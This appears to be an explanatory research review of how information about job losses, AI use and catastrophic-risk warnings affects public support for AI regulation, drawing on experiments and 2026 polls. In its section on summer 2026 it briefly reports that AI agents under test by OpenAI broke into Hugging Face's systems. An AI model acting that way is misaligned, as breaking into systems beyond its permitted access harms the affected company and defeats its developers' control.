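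It probably doesn't explain most of the link. If everyone had answered consistently, the average scores for supporting and opposing the same regulation would add up to 8, and they added up to 8.3. Bullock and colleagues also checked whether a single underlying factor dominated all their measures. That factor accounted for 37% of the variation, below the customary warning level of 50%, though they accept that this check can't rule the problem out. They add that a questionnaire so focused on AI risk may have influenced people's answers.

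In the seven-country survey, people who gave a neutral answer about AI's risk supported regulation slightly less than people who called the risk low. That is hard to explain if support simply rises with perceived danger. Some of the neutral group may habitually choose the middle of every scale, which would make them look less supportive than average because average support for regulation was well above the midpoint.

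An experiment that gives new information to randomly chosen people avoids most of these problems, because those who receive it and those who don't should have the same answering habits and general unease on average. Heinrich and Witko did this with news about technology and jobs, and the average response was modest.

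## Does learning about job losses make people want AI regulated?

Learning about job losses makes people only slightly more likely to want AI regulated, and the effect may not last. In an experiment with more than 11,000 people, a gloomy forecast about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by about seven percentage points, but the researchers could no longer detect any effect two months later. Results from other experiments differ on which policies people favor after learning about job losses, and some found no change at all. Whether AI also creates jobs seems to matter more, since people are much more willing to accept AI that destroys jobs if it also creates some.

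### A forecast of fewer jobs

Battiston and colleagues ran the large experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read nothing. The researchers divided everyone else at random into three groups of about 2,700, and each group read a different statement by a fictional politician. These readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. All participants then answered the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" and gave two arguments for their view.

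In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | What it forecast | What it promised | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs, worse conditions | Policies to protect workers | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | An uncertain future, with gains and losses | Policies to protect workers and promote AI | +4.0 | +5.5 |
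| Optimistic | New jobs, higher productivity | Policies to promote AI | −2.6 | −2.9 |

The 6.7-point rise has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The optimistic statement also promised government action, yet demand for intervention fell among people who read it, so reading about government action does not by itself explain the rise. The promise to protect workers may still have contributed.

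A politician can intervene without regulating, for example by paying for retraining, so the researchers let people choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, a category that combined stronger rules for AI and social media with breaking up monopolies. The optimistic statement raised support about as much as the pessimistic one, so the forecast of job losses probably wasn't the reason, and reading anything about AI and the economy may have had the same effect.

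Support for redistribution and education rose in the same way. Battiston and colleagues' results show small rises in demand for both redistribution and regulation of big technology companies, although their discussion concludes that the statements increased neither. The forecast did affect support for taxing firms that use robots, which was clearly higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

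The follow-up survey, in December 2024 and January 2025, reached 2,991 of the original participants. It found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. With so few people left in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, though they would probably have noticed one as large as the original. They also point out that much had happened between the surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. A campaign that repeated its message might do better than a single statement, but the experiment didn't test repetition.

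The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses mainly if they had been optimistic about AI and work beforehand. Few people were optimistic. When the researchers asked for opinions in an open question, they classed only 11% of the control group's answers as optimistic and 37% as pessimistic. By 2026 nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so there would be even fewer people left to convince with a new warning.

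Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes two of them. In Gallego et al. (2022), information about technological risk made people in Spain more supportive of slowing technological change, but not of compensating those who lose out. Zhang (2022) told people about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. Their beliefs about the risk changed but their policy preferences did not, so the lack of effect on preferences can't be put down to people ignoring the information.

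Job losses may also influence voters less when AI causes them. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and co-authors which found that automation and AI did less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers. One possible explanation is that voters can blame offshoring on a foreign country or a trade deal, but have no such obvious target to blame for AI. That may have changed now that AI companies are household names.

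Researchers have registered further experiments. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* will test how different kinds of information about AI affect people's beliefs. It will also measure support for regulating AI separately from support for redistribution, which would avoid the ambiguity of "intervene". *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* plans to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. If it compared two of these groups on a yes-or-no question, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the 6.7 points that Battiston and colleagues found. More detailed answer scales would improve those odds, but a finding of "no effect" from groups this small would need to be interpreted cautiously.

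### Their own jobs or other people's?

Heinrich and Witko used news stories about either routine or white-collar work. They expected the stories to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job was covered.

As a made-up example, suppose that office workers' support for regulation rose by six points after they read an article about white-collar jobs, and by four after they read one about routine jobs. The second article isn't about their work, so the four points would suggest concern for other people and the extra two self-interest. But the white-collar article might be more alarming. To rule that out, the researchers would also have to look at routine workers, who should respond more to the article about routine jobs if self-interest matters. If everyone responds more to the white-collar article, the difference is due to the article rather than self-interest.

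In the real experiment the average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. Perhaps people need some knowledge of technology to connect a news story with their own jobs. An accountant who knows what a language model can do may be more likely than a colleague who has never used one to recognise her own tasks in an article about AI and office work.

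The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, though. People who know a lot about technology probably differ from others in education and occupation, and may read such articles more carefully. Any of these could explain their stronger reaction. A finding that depends on one subgroup also needs a replication, and nobody seems to have published a direct one.

Battiston and colleagues found clearer evidence of sociotropic concern, in which people respond to a threat to the country's jobs rather than to their own. At the end of the survey, people estimated their chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years. The pessimistic statement had increased demand for intervention without significantly changing these estimates, so fear for one's own job is unlikely to explain the increase. But the statement was about the whole economy and gave people little reason to revise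 their view of their own prospects, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a credible threat to their own jobs.

A more personal message can also affect support for regulation. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, including AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. So people may be moved by self-interest when they see the technology doing their work, and by concern for society as a whole when a politician talks about the economy. Most people learn about AI and jobs from the news, which is usually closer to the second case.

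In *New Technology, New Employment Threat*, Grant, Green and Evans surveyed people in Britain and the United States to compare how well exposure to AI at work and worry about the national economy, the labour market or democracy predict the regulation people want. Including democracy is useful because concern for society as a whole can lead someone to want regulation for reasons unrelated to employment.

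### What happens when people use AI themselves

Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using AI rather than being told what it might do to jobs. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three tasks. Participants had to improve a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judge two texts with opposing views on a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly assigned 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it.

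Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more hostile to AI, contrary to the researchers' predictions. The table shows the share of people without ChatGPT who agreed with each statement, or thought it likely, and the change among those who used it.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19% | −2.7 (not significant) |
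| I will lose my job because my technology skills are too weak | 9% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 |

Few experiments measure fear of job loss, fear for humanity and support for government limits on AI together. In this one, support for limits fell along with the belief that AI threatens humanity, while people's fear for their own jobs barely changed. Lower concern about catastrophe may not be why support fell, because people who used ChatGPT also came to expect more benefits from AI, and that alone could have made them less keen on restricting it. Getting ChatGPT's help with three short tasks may simply have made AI seem more pleasant in every respect.

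The experiment also did not measure worry about other people's jobs, because both employment questions were about the respondent's own. Haslberger and colleagues nevertheless use such worry to explain another result. People who had used ChatGPT were more supportive of the government providing training for everyone who wants it, scoring 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale than the other group's average of 4.13. They were also slightly more in favour of guaranteed jobs and a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed, though both effects were only borderline significant. (One sentence in the article attributes the increases to the group without ChatGPT, but the regression results show the reverse.) The researchers argue that people saw how useful AI would be to them, realised that others might lose out, and wanted the government to help those people.

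This is plausible, but some of the study's results don't fit it well. At the end of the study, people wrote in their own words what they thought was most important in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. If using ChatGPT had made them worry about other workers, they should have written more about job losses and the need for support. Instead, they wrote slightly less about these and slightly more about the limitations of AI.

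The effect on support for the unemployed also depends on the share of men in the sample. Using ChatGPT raised men's support by 0.28 points and lowered women's by 0.29. Men made up two-thirds of the sample, and with equal numbers of men and women the average effect would have been about zero. Everyone read the same two texts for the basic-income task, but the group that read them with ChatGPT's help may also have picked up some sympathy for welfare from its answers.

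The same experience made people want more help for workers and fewer limits on AI. Retraining and unemployment benefits compensate for job losses rather than prevent them, so people who support these policies may see no reason to restrict AI. Campaigners who count them as supporters of AI regulation could be badly wrong.

However, all the participants had ChatGPT accounts when most people did not, and nearly 80% had a university degree. Most had used their accounts infrequently or never, and the results were similar when the researchers excluded frequent users. People who refuse to use AI might well react differently, and ChatGPT in 2023 could do far less of a person's job than current systems can.

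### When new jobs replace the old ones

Forecasts of job losses usually leave out who would gain from them. Researchers at four European and Korean institutions used SCOaPP-11, a survey of 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom and eight other European countries, to test whether knowing this affects support for regulation. They asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers in three situations: when firms make no extra profit, when firms' profits rise, and when new jobs appear as well.

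According to the online magazine Social Europe, support for strict regulation was highest when job losses brought no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when there were new jobs. The middle result is surprising because higher profits should have increased support for strict rules if people mainly resented companies for getting rich at workers' expense. People seem instead to have weighed the job losses against any benefits, counting profits as a small benefit and new jobs as a much larger one. Some may have assumed that profitable firms would pay more tax or eventually hire more people.

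Social Europe's article doesn't explain how the survey presented the three situations, so it's unclear how far to trust these differences. If the researchers assigned each person one situation at random, the differences between the groups show the effect of the situation. If everyone answered all three questions in a row, people may have varied their answers because they were comparing the situations, which would exaggerate the differences. The article also gives inconsistent fieldwork dates, "spring 2024" in its summary and "between 2024 and 2025" in the main text. Either way, people answered well before the AI incidents and warnings of summer 2026.

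Of the personal characteristics examined, political ideology best predicted people's answers, with those on the left wanting stricter rules than those on the right. But the employment consequences mattered at least as much. When new jobs accompanied the losses, people across the political spectrum wanted less regulation. Their predicted preference fell below "moderate" regulation in every group except the left, where it stayed just above. Radical-right voters reacted to the employment consequences as much as other voters did, even though many radical-right parties have sided with technology companies against regulation.

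Support for strict rules was also relatively low in Denmark and Norway. Social Europe's article suggests this may be because generous unemployment insurance makes job losses less frightening. France doesn't fit this explanation well, since its unemployment benefits are fairly generous but its support for strict rules was relatively high. With only 11 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of insurance from the other ways Scandinavia differs.

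### Jobs against privacy and fairness

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 conjoint experiment with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied randomly in seven features, including the risk of unemployment for the respondent and people like them, the creation of new jobs, the handling of private data, and discrimination.

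Because the features varied independently, Ehret could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm. The table gives these changes in percentage points, relative to the most harmless version of each feature. The exception is new jobs, where the comparison is with an algorithm that creates none.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
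|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Passes on private data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. The figures for discrimination in China and India and for private data in Chile are too small to distinguish from zero, and those for new jobs in India and private data in China are borderline.

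In every country, the effects of the unemployment risk and the new jobs nearly cancelled out, or the new jobs had the larger effect. The two effects sum to between +2 points in Germany and Chile and −6 in China. People were about as willing to allow an algorithm that both threatened their jobs and created new ones as an algorithm that did neither. Ehret points out that the risk fell on the respondent and people like them, while the new jobs would benefit society. People seem to have let a gain for others offset a danger to themselves, although some may have expected to get one of the new jobs.

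Ehret also found that the effects of unemployment risk and job creation did not depend on the skills people's occupations required. This adds little to the evidence against self-interest. The experiment told everyone directly how large their risk was, so a surgeon and a data-entry clerk who both read that their risk was high had the same reason to object.

The other features show that jobs were only part of what people cared about. Ehret calculated how people would respond to an algorithm with every ethical fault: it discriminated, passed on data without consent, made choices between people and money, and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and carried little risk of unemployment, people were no less likely than average to choose to prohibit it, and Germans were more likely. When an algorithm had none of these faults but threatened jobs without creating any, Germans were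 less likely than average to prohibit it, and people in the other countries were about as likely as average.

Ehret concludes that ethical problems far outweigh economic benefits. That comparison is a little unfair because it sets four ethical faults against two economic features. Their individual effects are closer in size. In the United Kingdom, a high risk of unemployment raised the chance of prohibition by 11 percentage points, and discrimination raised it by 10. In Germany, the figures were 15 and 17. Privacy had a larger effect than unemployment in both countries.

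None of the seven features involved catastrophe. Researchers have studied that concern mainly by showing people warnings. An updated version of the study could add a catastrophic risk, such as a small chance that the system escapes human control, to compare concern about catastrophe with concern about job losses on the same policy decision. It would need a larger sample, because 932 people in five countries is fewer than 200 per country on average. The Indian participants were also unusually young, urban and educated.

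Ehret's participants also couldn't allow both algorithms or prohibit both. The results therefore show which features make one system less acceptable than another, but not how many people want to ban AI that causes unemployment. Ehret did also ask people to rate their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale, which doesn't force a choice, and the results were very similar.

### How people hear about new jobs

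Both SCOaPP-11 and Ehret's experiment told people what would happen to employment. In real life nobody knows, and people have to decide whether to believe a company or politician who promises new jobs. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how such a promise might work. It reduced demand for intervention by only 2.6 points, entirely among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The outcomes are too different for an exact comparison, but a forecast of new jobs seems to have much less effect than telling people as a fact that the jobs will exist.

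People might find actual hiring more convincing than a forecast, and actual layoffs more alarming. Heinrich, Archer and Witko, in *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, have designed two linked experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States that use news stories about well-known regional firms. They expect people's feelings about AI to depend on whether a firm lays off workers, regardless of how well the firm is doing, and those feelings to shape the policies people want. SCOaPP-11 suggests that this may be slightly too simple, since higher profits did make people somewhat more tolerant of job losses. But its respondents were judging an abstract trade-off, and a story about a local employer that makes record profits while dismissing half its staff could easily make people less tolerant.

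## Do warnings and incidents of catastrophic risk raise support for regulation?

Warnings about catastrophe make people more likely to think that AI could cause one, but there is little evidence on whether they make people want stricter rules. The largest experiment measured support for AI policies, but the published article omits those results. No known experiment compares the effects of a warning about extinction or loss of control with those of a warning about job losses on the same policy question. The real incidents and warnings of summer 2026 hardly changed the share of American voters who fear for humankind. Opposition to one military use of AI grew over the same period, but support for a pause seems no higher than in 2023.

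### Headlines about the end of humanity

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

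Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep tone and political slant consistent across the groups.

Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about humanity's survival changed the answers, in points on each scale.

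| Belief about AI | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| It could cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (not significant) |
| It could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| It could cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
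| Immediate harm would be significant | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would normally look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction. The table uses the corrected results.

The headlines consistently raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the 0.42-point fall in how significant people thought those harms would be. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study found no similar fall. In the first study, the headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because reading about extinction makes AI seem more powerful in general. *Worries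 about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this research to support its wider claim that one worry about AI usually adds to the others.

People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if they were thinking of the end of humanity. Immediate harms included job losses, bias and misinformation, and the article doesn't report job losses separately, so a rise in worry about the other harms could have hidden a fall in worry about jobs.

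Across the studies, the researchers measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed a petition. Study 2 also measured support for AI governance and policies. The article discusses only the outcomes related to distraction, so it doesn't report whether the headlines changed any of these measures, but the data are public and someone could check. Comparing the two groups in Study 2 that read about risks would come close to the comparison campaigners need, although only some of the immediate harms concern work. With about 750 people in each group, this comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

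Any effect on policy views was probably small. A quarter of a point on a five-point scale is usually between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who scored a full standard deviation higher on perceived risk rated their support for bans about one point higher on a seven-point scale. Even if perceived risk caused that whole difference, five headlines would raise support for bans by only about a quarter of a point. Months of news coverage could do more if the effects last and add up.

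### Warnings attached to a pause

In spring 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults about it that April. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the view of others who disagreed. It estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had asked about the same letter in three ways, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, and found support of 58% to 61%.

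Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording explains the lower figure. That may be only part of the reason, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support was still 60%. The two polls also drew on different pools of respondents. Every version mentioned the letter, so the comparison can't show how many people would have supported a pause without hearing a warning.

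In the same Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause. The link with support for a federal AI regulator, modeled on the agency that approves medicines, was weaker and not robust. As in the German survey, concern about catastrophic risk may matter more for how far people think rules should go than for whether they want any.

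Fear of very powerful AI can't be the only reason people supported a pause. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, yet they were more supportive of a pause.

Another well-known warning came in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't propose any particular policy. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other priorities were more important. 36% gave this reason, and many of them mentioned climate change. Some people may reject a warning about AI because they think it competes with a cause they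 care about more, even if they accept that the danger is real.

A longer and more forceful warning can change how likely people think catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, as their high starting estimate suggests, and there was no comparison group. The survey included a question on whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, but none on whether people wanted a pause, a treaty or a ban.

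*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing job-loss fear with catastrophic-risk concern. It tested messages on 1,063 people and compared how they responded, but it did not test whether the messages changed their support for a policy.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Real events can expose people to far more than five headlines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another AI developer, over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development that month. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown.

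Pollsters asked a few questions before and after some or all of these events, apparently in the same words. Reuters and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), report two comparisons from the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Straits Times reports another from September, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports one broken down by political ideology.

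| View | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | about the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | Reuters |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) | United Daily News |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |
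| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | YouGov |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | YouGov |

The question about humankind gives the clearest comparison, because it was asked both before the break-in and after the calls for a slowdown, and the answers showed no noticeable change. The question about AI's impact on society is less useful because the August poll came after the break-in, so the comparison can show only the effect of later events. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll's margin of error as 3 points. The margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about 4 points, so there may have been no rise.

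The large rise among liberals could have happened at any time in three years. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race also changes considerably without any obvious incident. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. The share was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and reportedly back at 43% in June 2025. A change of five or ten points after July 2026 would therefore not have shown that the break-in caused it.

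Politics may explain more of the rise among liberals than the incidents do. In May 2023, Reuters reported that 70% of Donald Trump's voters thought AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. By September 2026 the order had reversed. Figures from a Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), imply that 72% of voters on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The two polls asked different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Trump has strongly supported AI as president, which gives his opponents a reason to distrust it more and his supporters a reason to worry less.

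Democrats' other worries about AI have grown too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also covers an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. A break-in by runaway agents is unlikely to have caused that increase, but a general turn against AI would explain both changes.

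Opinion of AI was also worsening before July. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey from late June, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. YouGov had found in May that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of those interviews probably took place before the break-in, since the article appeared only about two weeks after it. Even a clear rise between August 2025 and October 2026 could have been part of these trends.

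### Why support for rules can rise when fear does not

A survey question about whether AI "could" endanger humankind can miss changes in concern, because everyone who thinks it possible will agree. Someone who vaguely suspected it in 2025 and was firmly convinced in 2026 would have agreed both times, but might have wanted a law only in 2026. The share who agree can also stay flat if Democrats become more afraid while Republicans become less afraid.

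People can also want more rules because they have lost confidence in existing safeguards. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In October, Reuters reported that 57% of voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. After the break-in, a person who had trusted the companies to contain their systems might want the government to step in, even if they thought extinction no more likely than before.

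Evidence that support for rules rose is mixed. The eight-point increase in opposition to AI that chooses military targets is too large to be sampling error, since the October poll had a margin of 2 points. The question concerns human control over a deadly technology, so the increase may partly reflect concern about catastrophic risk. But people may have been reacting to news about war, or to a president they did not trust with such weapons.

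Support for a pause shows no such increase. In the Politico poll, taken just after Amodei's call for a slowdown, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause, and YouGov's figures were higher. The earlier polls asked about a particular letter from technology leaders, while Politico contrasted a pause with continued development, so the small drop may not reflect a change in opinion. A large shift towards a pause should still have been visible despite the different wording. A milder proposal had more support in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month as Politico's, with 55% saying that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% saying it would be bad.

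Support for a pause may have become more partisan. Rethink Priorities found no shift in support by political identity in 2023, whereas The Blaze's figures for the Politico poll show 58% support on the left and 44% on the right. Results from other questions asked the same month differ on how deep the division is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, but CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. Any partisan divide has not prevented agreement on regulation in general, since a majority in both parties, including 61% of Republicans, supported stricter regulation in October.

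Judging by the November exit polls, AI probably became more important to voters, although no poll seems to have used the same wording before and after July to measure how high people rank it. In a conversation that The Argument published about its early-summer poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. Another participant compared AI with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular before it happened, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Abortion then affected far more votes, without voters needing to change their minds about it.

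A better test of the 2026 incidents' effect would follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, including 1,241 whom it had also interviewed in February or March. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, the day after the interviews ended. Another round of interviews with the same people could therefore show who became more afraid after the news came out, and whether they were also the ones who came to want stricter rules.

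## Which warnings do people say they would act on?

Americans say that warnings about jobs would do the most to make them act on AI, and warnings about human extinction the least, according to an October 2025 test of 18 messages by Trippenbach and colleagues. In a larger British trial since then, warnings about job loss also did much better than warnings about extinction. Neither study shows that fear for jobs gets people to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to their work with political action.

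### Why lawmakers can ignore a popular idea

Large majorities want AI regulated, but strict laws have been slow to pass. A technology founder's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, but that the government's AI bill has stalled. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found that 81% of voters in American states with competitive Senate races preferred some guardrails on AI, while only 6% preferred no regulation.

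A lawmaker has little reason to act on such a majority if few of the people in it would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 voters in a district want an AI law and 200 don't. If 10 of the supporters and 15 of the opponents would switch parties over it, a lawmaker loses 15 votes by backing the law and 10 by blocking it. The Forum post also counts 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, who will notice how she votes even if the public doesn't.

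Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument from political science. They cite research by Jason Barabas to argue that elites and institutions, more than public opinion, decide policy on issues that the public ranks low. Campaigns that drew public attention to an issue, such as civil rights or climate, have sometimes changed policy. Attention isn't always enough, though. Gun violence, a counterexample given in the Forum post, has received a great deal of attention in the United States but has led to little federal legislation.

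Surveys differ on how important people consider AI as an issue. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. Some of the rise is probably real, as the November exit polls also suggest, but asking about the next five years also favours a technology that people expect to grow.

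### How the message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the warnings most likely to turn mild agreement into pressure on politicians. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 online questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and respondents picked the best and the worst, a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff).

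The paper describes the "best" message both as the one most likely to make someone take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and as the most compelling one. These can differ, because someone might find a warning about biological weapons very compelling but have no idea what she could do about it.

Between them, respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

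score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

In a made-up example, a message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,540, or about 0.20. Scores can range from −1 to 1. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, so it would score about zero.

MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because many people give everything a high rating. But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. The average would be zero whether all 18 messages led people to call their senator or none led anyone to act.

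Two messages can also get the same score even though people react to them very differently. A message that everybody finds middling scores zero, and so does one that 30% of people pick as best and 30% as worst. A campaign might well prefer the divisive message, since a few thousand committed people can do more for it than millions who mildly approve.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Jobs scored highest and children second. The table gives the overall result for each theme and the groups that stood out.

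| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over responded strongly |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women, responded strongly |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people responded most |
| Inequality | Leaned towards "worst" | People aged 25 to 34 responded strongly |
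| Mental health | Leaned towards "worst" | People aged 35 to 44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth among the youngest adults, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". An organization that recruits on university campuses therefore has less reason than others to drop the subject.

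Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored below zero only because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two averaged zero. An awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. More respondents wouldn't have helped, because with 3,540 showings the margin of error for a single message is already only about 0.02 or 0.03.

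Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme of a message matters more than how it is written. But results for the therapist message and from *UK Compass*, a British study of voters that tested five policy messages, suggest that the writing matters a good deal. The strongest messages in *UK Compass* named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done about it. A warning about extinction can include all of these as easily as one about jobs.

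The authors wrote the messages, ran the test and interpreted the scores. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they argue in the paper for the kind of public campaign that such organisations run. But they don't seem to have hoped for this result, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to take up the cause themselves.

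### Why might extinction warnings score badly?

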